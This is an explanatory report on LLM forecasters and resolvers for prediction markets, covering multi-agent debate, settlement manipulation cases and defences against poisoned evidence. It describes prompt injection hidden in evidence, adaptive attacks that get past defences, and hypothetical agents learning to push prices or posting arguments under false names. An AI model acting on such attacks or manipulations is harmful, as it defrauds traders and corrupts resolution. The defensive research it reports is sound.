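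Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in the right answer, as if it had seen seven votes for it and three against. It then reads the answers of two similar agents, each with a 70% chance of being right. On average, this adds 1.4 votes for the right answer and 0.6 against, so the agent's new confidence averages 8.4/12, which is still 70%. In this model, debate can move an agent's confidence in either direction but doesn't change it on average. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) Kota's 45 changes for the worse and 43 for the better fit this pattern well.

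The argument assumes that agents count each other's answers without judging the reasons behind them. If agents can recognise a better argument, debate should help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 Metaculus questions, then revised their forecasts after reading each other's reasoning. When all three had the same information, the revised group forecasts gave about 2% more probability to the actual outcomes (p = 0.017). Groups made up of three copies of the same model did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

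Different models evidently pick up different things, but the effect is small. Schneider and Schramm also didn't adjust for having run four comparisons, and a standard adjustment would raise the p-value to about 0.07. They had expected a larger benefit when each model received different information. The gain was about the same size and wasn't statistically significant, but the test was weak because the added information hadn't improved the models' forecasts.

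### When each agent holds different evidence

Debate has more to offer if the agents know different things. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built a system called InfoDelphi on this idea and tested it on 375 Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents. For a question with the full 30, it works as follows:

1. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question.
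2. It gives the top 15 to all three agents and deals out the rest, five to each.
3. Each agent gives a probability and explains it.
4. The agents read each other's probabilities and explanations and revise their forecasts.
5. The system averages the log-odds of the revised forecasts, with more weight for those further from 50%.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, InfoDelphi's Brier score was 0.178 (lower is better). The score was 0.206 without step 4 and 0.211 when the agents saw each other's probabilities but not the explanations. A third round of forecasts made the score worse (0.196), probably because the agents had already exchanged their useful information.

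In one example, debate led three agents to the right answer when a majority vote on their first answers would have been wrong. The question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to the public sale of a cryptocurrency called Monad. Two agents had read about a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale and put the chance at 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange Coinbase that gave the amount as $276 million, and put the chance at 1%. After reading the third agent's explanation, the other two also changed their estimates to 1%.

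Whether dividing the evidence caused the better scores is less clear. The full system scored 0.178, compared with 0.193 when all the agents received all the documents. However, Li and colleagues report that the full system averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Using that average, the advantage over shared evidence is only 0.004, less than the normal variation between runs. The benefit of letting the agents read each other's explanations is better supported, because the three-run average without this step was 0.208. DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved, from 0.184 to 0.163, though the smaller Llama 4 Scout improved only from 0.209 to 0.204.

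Some of these questions were closer to resolution than to forecasting. In an example about another token sale, one agent's documents included a Polymarket page showing that the market had resolved No. Such questions make the scores less useful as a measure of forecasting but more relevant to resolvers, which also have to find a decisive fact among misleading ones.

Agents don't always share what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave four GPT-4.1 agents seven common facts and one private fact each, and the agents needed the private facts to reach the right decision. They did well when each had all the facts, but in discussion they focused on the common facts and often left out their private ones. Groups of people make the same mistake, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026). Asking each agent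 to explain its forecast, as InfoDelphi does, may reduce the problem, but an agent can still leave a crucial document out of its explanation.

Debate also fails when the private evidence is all of the same kind. For a question on whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three agents had reports of strikes in June 2025 and put the probability at 98%. After reading each other's explanations, they raised it to between 99.5% and 99.8%. The market resolved No, probably because its rules didn't count the June strikes, and the agents couldn't learn that from each other's reports of those strikes.

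### Which questions to refer to people

A platform could use several models to decide which questions to refer to people, instead of having the models settle every question. It would refer a question when the models or the evidence disagree. In Kota's voting version, unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time and split votes only 57.82%. Unanimous answers were right 97.87% of the time when the models' average confidence was above the median of 0.91, and 75.42% when it was lower. For split votes, higher confidence made no difference to accuracy.

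The table applies these results to 10,000 contracts.

| What the platform resolves automatically | Contracts referred to people | Wrong automatic payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Every majority answer | 0 | 1,707 |
| Unanimous answers | 1,775 | 959 |
| Unanimous answers with high confidence | 5,265 | 101 |

The strictest rule prevents most of the wrong payouts but leaves more than half of the work to people. If each referred contract took 13 minutes, as in Bosse and colleagues' manual check, reviewing all 5,265 would take about 1,140 hours. Reviewing only the split votes would take about 385 hours.

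The best rule for referring questions to people depends on how much money is at stake. Kota cites research recommending that a program refer a question to a person if the person is more likely to be right. A platform also has to pay for the review. If the models are wrong with probability e, a person is wrong with probability h, and a wrong payout does damage D, a review that costs c is worthwhile when (e − h)D > c. Suppose people are wrong 1% of the time and a review costs $20. For unanimous answers with low confidence, where e is about 25%, D must exceed about $85. For unanimous answers with high confidence, where e is about 2%, D must exceed about $1,800.

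The 97.87% accuracy may not hold on new questions, because Kota chose and tested the rule on the same data. Using the median as the cutoff limits this problem, since he didn't search for the best-performing value. The figure also rests on only 12 errors in 563 answers. If the questions were independent, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 3.7%, but the markets overlap, which widens the range. A platform should set the cutoff on older markets and test it on later ones.

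It should also repeat the test whenever it changes a model or adds new types of questions. The confidence scores are the models' own estimates, so 0.91 from one model may not mean the same as 0.91 from another. Agreement can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, but 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. These were repeated answers from a single, older model, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Kota's panel. In a smaller check, however, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

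Kota proposes letting the models answer that the evidence is insufficient. If even one of his models had been able to give that answer, some of the 114 unanimous mistakes would have gone to a person. The number is unknown, because a model that misses a gap in the evidence will still give a verdict.

### False evidence that makes every model agree

Referral based on disagreement is weakest against poisoned evidence. If all the models read the same false report that the regulator rejected drug X, they may all answer No, and the platform will pay out without human review. Kota acknowledges this risk but didn't test it. He suggests that if a false report convinced only two of the three models, the split vote would at least trigger a referral.

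Zhang and Stadie's experiments allow a rough estimate of how often a false article would lead three models to the same wrong answer. A false article among the passages a model read reversed about 75% of the forecasts it contradicted on prediction-market questions. At that rate, all three models would follow the article in 42% of cases if they react independently, and in 75% if they always react the same way. A resolver may be harder to mislead than a forecaster, because genuine reports of the outcome often exist by the time it looks. Requiring high confidence might not help much, since the forecasters rarely expressed any doubt about the invented events.

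Giving the models different evidence offers only limited protection. If the false report reaches just one of three independent models, the other two can outvote it. But InfoDelphi gives every agent the documents that best match the question, and these would probably include an article written to influence the answer. Even if the article reached only one agent, the debate could spread it. The agent with the Coinbase page persuaded the others by citing a precise figure, and an agent with a fabricated page could do the same. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend checking the evidence and the reliability of its sources.

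Letting each model search separately doesn't solve the problem either. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the systems whose agents wrote their own queries still found the planted article in most runs. If a platform refers contracts to people only when the models disagree, it will miss attacks that mislead all the models in the same way. It can therefore also refer contracts with a lot of money at stake when the models agree, and have people check a random sample of the other unanimous answers.

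## Manipulating the fact or the source on which a market settles

A trader can try to change the outcome on which a contract pays, instead of moving the contract's price. This can be far more profitable, because a losing contract bought for 5 cents then pays a dollar. In the best-measured case, traders appear to have moved the price of bitcoin for a few seconds to win bets on Polymarket. Other cases involve an airport thermometer, an online map and the meaning of the word "suit". No language-model agent is known to have taken part in any of these cases, but several involve weaknesses an agent could exploit or tricks it could fall for.

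There are four possible targets:

| Target | Example from the drug X market |
|---|---|
| The event | Someone pressures an official to delay the approval until July |
| The source | Someone alters the entry in the regulator's register |
| The reading of the criteria | Holders of No contracts persuade the voters that a conditional approval doesn't count |
| The resolver | A voter who holds No contracts votes No whatever the register shows |

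### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays a dollar if bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. Until August, Polymarket compared a single price at the start with a single price at the end. Someone who held "Up" contracts could therefore win by buying enough bitcoin just before the end.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* analyses 16,073 of these five-minute rounds, up to 8 April. In the median round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Bitcoin typically moved by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a small push to the price could often decide the result.

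The settlement price came from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who pushed the price on Binance could still move the combined price, because traders who exploit price differences between exchanges keep those prices almost equal.

After Polymarket launched these contracts, the net amount that traders bought or sold on Binance in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than in a period in 2025 before the launch. The increase was nearly four times as large in the 6% of rounds where the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents, which is where pushing bitcoin's price is most likely to change the outcome. In those rounds, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. Price changes caused by news tend to last, so the reversal suggests that many of these orders were unrelated to news about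 bitcoin.

### The $8.2 million

To find individual cases, the researchers divided the net trading in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second figure from earlier in the same round. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated. In each of these 1,613 rounds, the final figure was at least 16 times the typical one. The ratio doesn't use the contract's price or the outcome, so it can't favor rounds in which a push succeeded.

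A wallet then counted as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the labelled rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million before fees in the labelled rounds and roughly broke even in the others. In the labelled rounds, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

The $8.2 million is a rough estimate of what manipulators earned. The researchers chose the wallets by profit and did not observe intentions, so some owners may just have been lucky. Lucky traders would also break even elsewhere, as these wallets did. Some labelled rounds probably weren't manipulated. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, 6.2% of rounds still passed the same threshold, although pushes no longer worked. Ordinary bursts of trading may therefore account for as many as six in ten labelled rounds. However,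 the method misses manipulators who spread their profits over many wallets.

The outcomes are better evidence because they don't depend on picking profitable wallets. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a final burst favored it, then how often it won in unlabelled rounds.

| Period in 2026 | Settlement price | Favorite at 50–60% | Favorite at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February–8 April | Single price | 65% / 41% | 34% / 1% |
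| 20 May–6 August | Single price | 66% / 40% | 27% / 0.7% |
| 14 August–31 October | 60-second average | 24% / 46% | 2.5% / 2.0% |

A large innocent order could also change the result of a round, so these figures show that pushes worked but not that anyone intended them to. The evidence of intent is that the bursts began with the new contract and were concentrated in undecided rounds.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can buy bitcoin to offset this risk. These purchases could push the price above its starting level without anyone meaning to manipulate it. The researchers argue that a contract almost certain to win or lose barely responds to small changes in the bitcoin price, so a market maker has little to hedge. Yet bursts against the favorite overturned about a third of these near-certain outcomes. They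 add that market makers' exposure built up steadily over the five minutes, while the bitcoin trading came in a single burst at the end.

The argument about near-certain contracts is the more convincing of the two. Some late hedging would be normal for a contract that still costs about 50 cents, because the amount of bitcoin needed to hedge it grows steeply in the final seconds.

Manipulation can also hurt people who never trade with a manipulator. In a theoretical model, bitcoin market makers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to push the price up, so they raise their prices less in response. Suppose bitcoin falls early in the round and ordinary late purchases would normally bring it back to its starting price. Because market makers now respond less, the price may stop just short, and everyone who holds Up loses. A manipulator can make up for this by buying more often at the right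 moment, but an ordinary holder can't. In the model's numerical example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

### Why an average is harder to push

On 7 August, about three weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study's first version, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds.

Suppose bitcoin starts a round at $100,000 and has stood at $99,990 for the last minute. A trader holds 400 Up contracts, which now cost 30 cents each. Making them win would raise their value by 70 cents each, or $280 in total. Assume each bitcoin the trader buys raises the price by $5 and that the price falls back before the trader can sell.

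- **Single price:** Bitcoin must rise by $10, so the trader buys two. They cost $5 more than the original price on average, and the trader loses $10 when selling them. The push makes a profit of $270.
- **60-second average:** If the push lasts ten seconds, it affects only a sixth of the average, so bitcoin must rise by $60. The trader buys 12 bitcoin at an average of $30 above the original price and loses $360. The push now costs $80 more than it earns.

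The price must rise six times as far, which takes six times as many bitcoin, each bought at six times the markup. The cost is therefore 36 times as high. The trader could instead hold the price $10 higher for the whole minute, but would have to keep buying as other people sold. Manipulation can still be profitable despite averaging. In this example, someone with 1,000 contracts would gain $700 from a push that cost $360.

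Averaging seems to have worked. Final bursts of trading no longer helped the side they favored and were no longer larger in undecided rounds. There was also little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price for the whole minute.

In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the paper's definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in the labelled rounds. Over an equally long period afterward, the same wallets made only $8,000 in such rounds. Some of this drop was to be expected, because traders picked for their past profits usually do worse later, so the change in outcomes is stronger evidence that averaging worked.

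Longer contracts may also be safer, because the price has more time to move away from its starting level, which makes a push less likely to change the outcome. On Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contract, final trading rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterward. But that comparison ends in February 2026, before the five-minute contract launched, so traders may not yet have discovered the opportunity.

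The wallet records don't show whether a person, a simple bot or a language-model agent placed the orders. Ordinary trading software can buy bitcoin ten seconds before a deadline. Chen and colleagues point out that a market's payment rule becomes the reward for an agent that learns by trading. If an agent can trade both bitcoin and bitcoin contracts, and its owner rewards it only for profit, it could learn to push the price without anyone suggesting the strategy. Chen and colleagues recommend not listing contracts that give people a reason to cause the event.

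### A thermometer in Paris

The bitcoin price changed, and Chainlink reported the change. In April 2026, by contrast, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport appears to have reported temperatures that were wrong for the area. Polymarket used the station to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature.

On the evening of 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. It had also jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April. Each spike set that day's high. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change. The two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than twice the usual amount for each day.

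Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that successful bets won $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with the station's data system. As of late April, the police were still investigating and nobody had confirmed the cause. Together, the isolated spikes and unusual bets make tampering likely, but they don't show who was responsible or whether the winners knew about it.

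Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. The new contracts still depended on a single station. Tampering with temperature readings could also harm people who don't bet, because airports use the readings to calculate take-off distances and decide whether to treat planes for frost, as The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* explains.

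There is no sign that an AI agent was involved. An automated resolver that followed the rules would have read the named station's figure and paid the same people, so it could have rewarded a fraud without making an error. But software did help expose the problem. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, noticed the first spike because he had set up automatic alerts for sudden temperature changes.

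*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi agreed in August to settle some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company. Weather trading on Kalshi was on course for $1.1 billion a year, according to the company. The Paris case suggests that people can sometimes control how the weather is measured, although Gil's headline calls these markets "nearly impossible to insider trade", since nobody controls the weather itself. Whether the new data are harder to falsify depends largely on how many instruments contribute to each figure.

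### A map, a webpage and a reporter

Online sources can be easier to change than physical instruments. a16z crypto describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that used a particular online map as its source. Someone allegedly edited the map to influence the outcome. The account leaves out who made the edit and whether it changed any payouts, so it is better evidence of a weakness than of a completed fraud. An agent would have no reason to doubt the edit if the rules required it to rely on that map alone.

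A source can also produce a disputed payout without manipulation. One contract asked when the US government shutdown would end and named the Office of Personnel Management's website as the source. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website didn't show the end of the shutdown until the 13th. According to a16z crypto, traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets.

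Traders who had bet on the 12th could fairly complain that the shutdown had ended that day. Traders who had bet on the 13th could reply that the rules referred to the website, and that anyone could have allowed for a slow update. The drug X contract avoids this problem because its rules use the approval date, even if the regulator publishes it later. A resolver that searched the news would probably have answered "the 12th", the day the shutdown ended, which was the wrong answer under the contract.

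Traders may also pressure the people who report events. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, but it doesn't describe the pressure or say that the story changed. If his claim is true, this was more worrying than a false article on an obscure website, because a changed story would have misled even a resolver that relies only on established news organisations.

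### A suit and a disputed election

People can also agree on the facts but dispute what the criteria mean. The market on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025 drew more than $200 million in trading. At a NATO summit, he wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Supporters of Yes could point to the BBC, the New York Post and other outlets that had called the outfit a suit. Supporters of No argued that it wasn't a matching set and that he wore no tie.

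Holders of UMA's token settled the dispute by voting for No. Traders who had bet on Yes complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the decision was subjective. Wen and colleagues report that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation. a16z crypto says the market first resolved to Yes and then flipped to No. In Wen and colleagues' account, people proposed and disputed both answers before the vote. This fits UMA's procedure better, because a proposed answer isn't final while people can still dispute it.

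Neither side needed to falsify anything, and an accurate description of the clothes would not have been enough to forecast the payout.

How the contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election should settle, with more than $6 million in trading, depended on the source used. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Maduro was the winner under a rule that relied on official information, while the opposition was the winner under one that relied on a consensus of credible reporting.

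When a contract settles on official results, traders have the advantage of knowing in advance who will announce them. But if a government falsifies an election, the contract pays out on the false result. Credible reporting may be closer to the truth, but somebody has to decide which outlets are credible and how much agreement is enough. According to a16z crypto, critics of one resolution said that it had ignored the rules and that traders had had "their money stolen".

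A language model wouldn't remove this problem. Two equally capable models could give opposite answers because one had instructions to follow official sources and the other to follow the press. People with money at stake would argue about those instructions, ideally before trading began.

Neither dispute is known to have involved AI agents, but agents could make similar disputes more common. An agent could search thousands of contracts for unclear rules much faster than a person. Trading on such ambiguities is legitimate. An agent could also write many arguments for one interpretation under different names, which would make it harder for voters to tell how many people held that view.

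### Voters with money on the outcome

The easiest way for a trader to influence how a market settles is to vote on the outcome. The Wall Street Journal found that UMA's voters sometimes have bets on the disputes they decide. This is a conflict of interest, but the finding doesn't show that these votes changed any results.

The incentive to vote falsely can be large. Suppose a voter holds 200,000 No contracts and has enough tokens to raise the chance of a No decision by 5 percentage points. Voting No then increases the expected value of the contracts by $10,000. UMA's penalty for voting with the minority may not deter a false vote, because if a group of large holders wins with a false answer, the honest voters pay the penalty.

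The market for credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, has similar conflicts. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has happened, and a16z crypto notes that critics have accused them of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions. Professional voters and an established industry body have evidently not solved the problem.

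The language-model judge that a16z crypto proposes would have no bets of its own, but the person who chooses the model, writes its instructions and selects its sources could hold contracts. If a company's agents trade on a market that another of its agents resolves, the company has the same conflict of interest as a UMA voter. Chen and colleagues recommend separating trading from resolution.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

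Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness human voters don't share. A model reads both evidence and instructions as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. A trader could publish a page that appears to report on drug X but also tells the model how to resolve the contract. Unlike a fabricated news report, this can work without persuading the model that something happened, because the model may follow the injected instruction instead of doing its task.

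Chen and colleagues warn that traders may plant such instructions in documents that a resolver reads, and they recommend testing resolvers against them. They do not base this warning on a measured success rate, and no one appears to have published one for a model that resolves prediction markets.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's share-trading agent, which changed 14% of its decisions when it read planted instructions. A resolver has a narrower task and may be easier to protect, but a trader would have more time to prepare a web page targeting one contract.

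Even a low success rate could make such an attack worthwhile. Suppose the regulator has clearly rejected drug X, so a Yes contract costs only 2 cents. If planted instructions made the resolver answer Yes 14% of the time and nobody disputed its answers, the contract would be worth 14 cents to the attacker. If people successfully disputed nine in ten of the wrong answers, it would be worth 1.4 cents, less than its price.

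## Admissibility checks and agreement across independent sources

An admissibility check is a test that evidence must pass before it may influence a forecast or a resolution. In published tests, such checks stopped most simple attacks with false news, but attackers who adapted to a check could get past it. The strongest combination of checks discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the forecaster's decisions when nobody was attacking. Requiring independent sources to agree could make attacks much harder, but neither of the two main studies of poisoned evidence tested such a rule.

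### Five documents about drug X

Suppose the drug X contract is in dispute on 5 July and the register's website has been down since June. The rules provide for this. The contract then settles on two independent reports, published by noon on 2 July, from a list of five news organisations. If there aren't two such reports, a person decides. The resolver goes through six checks:

1. Did the rules name the publisher before trading began?
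2. Did the document exist before the cut-off?
3. Did that publisher really issue it?
4. Does it address the criteria, which ask about an approval by 30 June?
5. Does its information come from somewhere other than the documents already accepted?
6. Do enough documents remain? If not, the resolver abstains.

Ordinary code can run the first three checks, so a language model never reads documents that fail and can't follow instructions hidden in them. The fourth and fifth checks require reading the documents.

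| Invented document | Result |
|---|---|
| Listed news agency, 28 June: the regulator's spokeswoman confirms the approval | Accepted |
| Listed newspaper, 28 June: repeats the agency's story | Fails check 5, not independent |
| Trade journal, 28 June: reports the approval | Fails check 1, not on the list |
| Page in a listed broadcaster's name, dated 29 June: the regulator refused approval | Fails check 2, because a crawler first found it on 4 July |
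| Listed newspaper, 20 May: an expert panel backs the drug | Fails check 4, because it reports no decision |

The page in the broadcaster's name would also have failed the third check, because the broadcaster never published it. Three of the five documents correctly reported the approval, but only one counts, so the contract goes to a person. A second independent report would have confirmed the approval, but it would not have settled whether a conditional approval counts under the contract.

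A resolver can abstain only if the platform has a procedure for it. On Polymarket, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), Yes, No and 50–50 are final values that lead to a payout, while "too early" sends the question back for another attempt. Another attempt works if better evidence is coming, but if the register stays offline, somebody has to decide without it. A forecaster can abstain more easily, by keeping its previous forecast and not trading.

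### Rules and dates that others can verify

Chen and colleagues recommend that a contract specify the admissible sources before trading begins. Otherwise, each side in a dispute can argue for whichever source favors it. They also recommend a period in which people can challenge the proposed outcome.

People should also be able to find out later which rules applied. Nechepurenko (2026), in *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome*, tried to do this for 25 Kalshi markets. He recovered the current rules for all 25, but for none of them did he find an earlier version of the rules or a datable record of the official release that should have settled the market. This doesn't mean that Kalshi settled any of them wrongly, and the sample is small. But an outsider couldn't have checked whether the rules had changed during trading. A platform could fix this by publishing a dated copy of the rules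 and of every document it relied on.

The date printed on a page is weak evidence of when the page appeared, because the publisher can enter any date. The time at which a crawler collected the page is safer, because somebody other than the publisher records it and a crawler can't collect a page that doesn't exist yet. A rule based on crawl time may exclude a genuine report that the crawler found days after publication, but it won't admit a page that somebody wrote after the cut-off and backdated.

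This rule works only if the resolver reads the crawler's stored copy, because the publisher may have changed the live page. It also does not stop false news that appears before the cut-off, as the false news in both poisoning studies did.

### What a signature or a web record proves

The third check is on who published a document. Lu and Zhang found that their forecasters ignored publishers' names, so they conclude that a separate program has to check the source. They call for signed news feeds and verified web addresses but did not test either.

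A publisher signs an article by using a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even a single character of the article has changed. A valid signature proves that somebody with the publisher's key signed this text. It doesn't prove when they signed it unless an independent service adds a timestamp, and it doesn't prove the text is true. If the Associated Press had automatically signed everything from its Twitter account in 2013, it would have signed the hackers' false report of explosions at the White House.

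Many useful sources don't digitally sign what they publish. A resolver could save a copy of a regulator's web page, but everyone else would have to trust that copy. An ordinary encrypted connection lets the resolver confirm that it has reached the right website, but it doesn't prove to others what the website sent, because the resolver's computer holds the same session keys as the website and could forge a record of the exchange.

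An authenticated web record includes a third party in the connection so that the visitor can't alter the page undetected. It proves that the website sent this page at this time, provided the third party didn't collude with the visitor. The page can still be wrong. A false temperature from the airport thermometer in Paris could have passed both this check and a signature check.

### When two sources count as one

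Suppose a resolver accepts a claim if at least two of three sources report it. As an illustration, say each source is wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and sources that are wrong all make the same false claim. The chance that at least two agree on it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

about a seventh of the error rate of a single source. Now add a 2% chance that all three repeat the same false story, for example from a mistaken press release. The chance of a false agreement rises to

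0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 0.027.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared origin, and adding sources won't remove it. Even if all three had to agree, the risk would still be just over 2%. Finding out where each report got its information is more useful.

Requiring more sources also means that the resolver will abstain more often. If each source has a 70% chance of reporting a genuine approval in time, at least two of the three will do so 78% of the time, but all three only 34% of the time. (These figures are also illustrative.)

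The calculation covers only honest mistakes. Someone who publishes false news on purpose can publish a second article almost as easily as the first. Agreement between sources therefore offers little protection unless the attacker would need to control several verified publishers, which is why the checks on the publisher come first.

A program can group articles with nearly identical wording and count them as one source. It will have more trouble with two newspapers that rewrite the same press release, because it has to work out where each newspaper got its information. A shared origin need not be a problem if the contract is about a drug regulator's decision and two reporters each call the regulator. If the contract were about whether the drug was safe, two reports of the regulator's opinion would be only one piece of evidence.

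When models read the same documents, as Kota's did, their agreement doesn't replace agreement between independent sources. Chen and colleagues would likewise count agreeing copies of one agent as a single source.

### Limiting the influence of one document

A forecaster can also limit the damage from a false document without identifying it, by making a separate forecast from each document and taking the median. Suppose five documents about drug X lead to forecasts of 35%, 38%, 40%, 43% and 55%, with a median of 40%. If an attacker replaces the highest forecast with 5%, the median falls only to 38%, whereas the mean falls from 42% to 32%. If the attacker replaces the two highest with 5% forecasts, the median falls to 35%, and if the attacker replaces three, it falls to 5%.

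The median forecast stays within the range of the honest forecasts as long as fewer than half are corrupted. An attacker who corrupts more than half can choose the median.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to provide a guarantee for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its system, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer separately from each group, and combines the answers so that no single group has much influence.

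For example, suppose the system answers a Yes/No question from ten passages, one per group, and an attacker can insert one passage, which displaces the lowest-ranked genuine one. If the other nine produce six votes for Yes and three for No, the inserted passage can't change the result, whatever it contains, so the system can certify the answer even against an attacker who knows how the defence works. If the vote is five to four, the inserted passage could produce a tie, so the system can't certify the answer.

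Voting works less well for free-text answers, because two models may word the same answer differently. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current news, and an ordinary system answered 69%. RobustRAG could certify a correct answer to 38% of the questions. In most tests, the attacker controlled one passage in ten. The system did better in practice than the certificates guaranteed, and two known types of attack succeeded about 10% of the time instead of over 90%.

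A certificate proves only that a limited number of bad passages can't change the answer, not that any passage is true. Xiang and colleagues also note that the method needs more useful genuine passages than malicious ones, and there may be only two or three genuine articles about a little-known drug.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) answers the question from each retrieved document separately, marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with documents that rank higher in the search results. Shen and colleagues prove that this almost always excludes the malicious documents when there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the program that detects contradictions makes few mistakes. With perfect detection, the method works as long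 as fewer than half are malicious.

The table compares the systems using GPT-4o-mini. The attack put planted instructions in the top-ranked document.

| System | News questions, no attack | News questions, attack | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 |

The first two columns show the share of correct answers, and the third shows a quality score out of 100. RobustRAG lost the most quality on long texts, which matters less for forecasters and resolvers because they mainly produce a number or a verdict. But neither study tested probabilities of future events.

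News is particularly difficult for methods that look for a majority. For example, one article on 28 June may report that the regulator has approved drug X, while nine older ones say it hasn't decided yet. All ten were accurate when published, but the largest set without a contradiction consists of the nine outdated ones. A forecaster or resolver would have to take the dates into account before comparing the documents.

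The two teams also disagree about whether search rankings indicate reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that they do, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers can manipulate both rankings and timestamps, which is the safer assumption for a system that searches a news archive by topic. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the highest-ranked false article averaged between third and fourth place because it closely matched the question. Web search rankings may be more useful because they also depend on a site's reputation.

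### Defences in the two poisoning studies

Lu and Zhang tested three defences with their simplest forecaster. The first was an allow-list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive. The second took the median of several separate forecasts, one from each document and one made without any documents. The third was a text-style filter that removed articles whose wording is unusually easy for a language model to predict, a common feature of machine-written text.

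Zhang and Stadie tested two defences with newer models. In the first, the forecasting model removed any passage it classified as fabricated before making its forecast. The second divided the archive into eight parts, ran a separate search and forecast on each, and took the median of the eight forecasts. A single false article is in only one part, so it can influence only one of the forecasts.

The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that moved to the attacker's side. In the last column, the attacker had adapted to the defence.

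| Defence | Simple attack, no defence | Simple attack, defence | Adapted attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list (Lu and Zhang) | 74% | 14% | 77% |
| One forecast per document (Lu and Zhang) | 56% | 18% | 52% |
| Text-style filter (Lu and Zhang) | 74% | all false articles removed | 67% |
| Model as judge (Zhang and Stadie) | 74% | 23% | 32% |
| Divided archive (Zhang and Stadie) | 82% | 14% | 38% |
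| Judge and divided archive (Zhang and Stadie) | 20% | 11% | 18% |

Without any attack, the reversal rate was about 12% in Lu and Zhang's tests and 9% to 20% in Zhang and Stadie's, so several of the defences stopped the simple attack almost completely. On ForecastBench's share questions, false articles that argued for the wrong direction lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points without the judge and caused no measurable loss with it.

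The 82% for the divided archive is a less realistic starting point, because in that test the false article reached all eight of the undefended system's forecasts. When the systems ran their own searches on ForecastBench questions, dividing the archive reduced reversals only from 22% to 14%.

Each defence failed against an attacker who had adapted to it, but some of these adapted attacks were weaker. The one that got past the judge reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the defence, while the simple attack reversed 74% on an undefended system. The judge therefore still limited what an attacker could achieve.

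The combination resisted the attack best. Zhang and Stadie count the 18% in the last row as a defeat, under a rule they set in advance. But the test covered only 42 questions, and the difference from the 9% of forecasts that reverse without an attack could be due to chance. The attack did change significantly more decisions than a plain re-run (17% compared with 9%).

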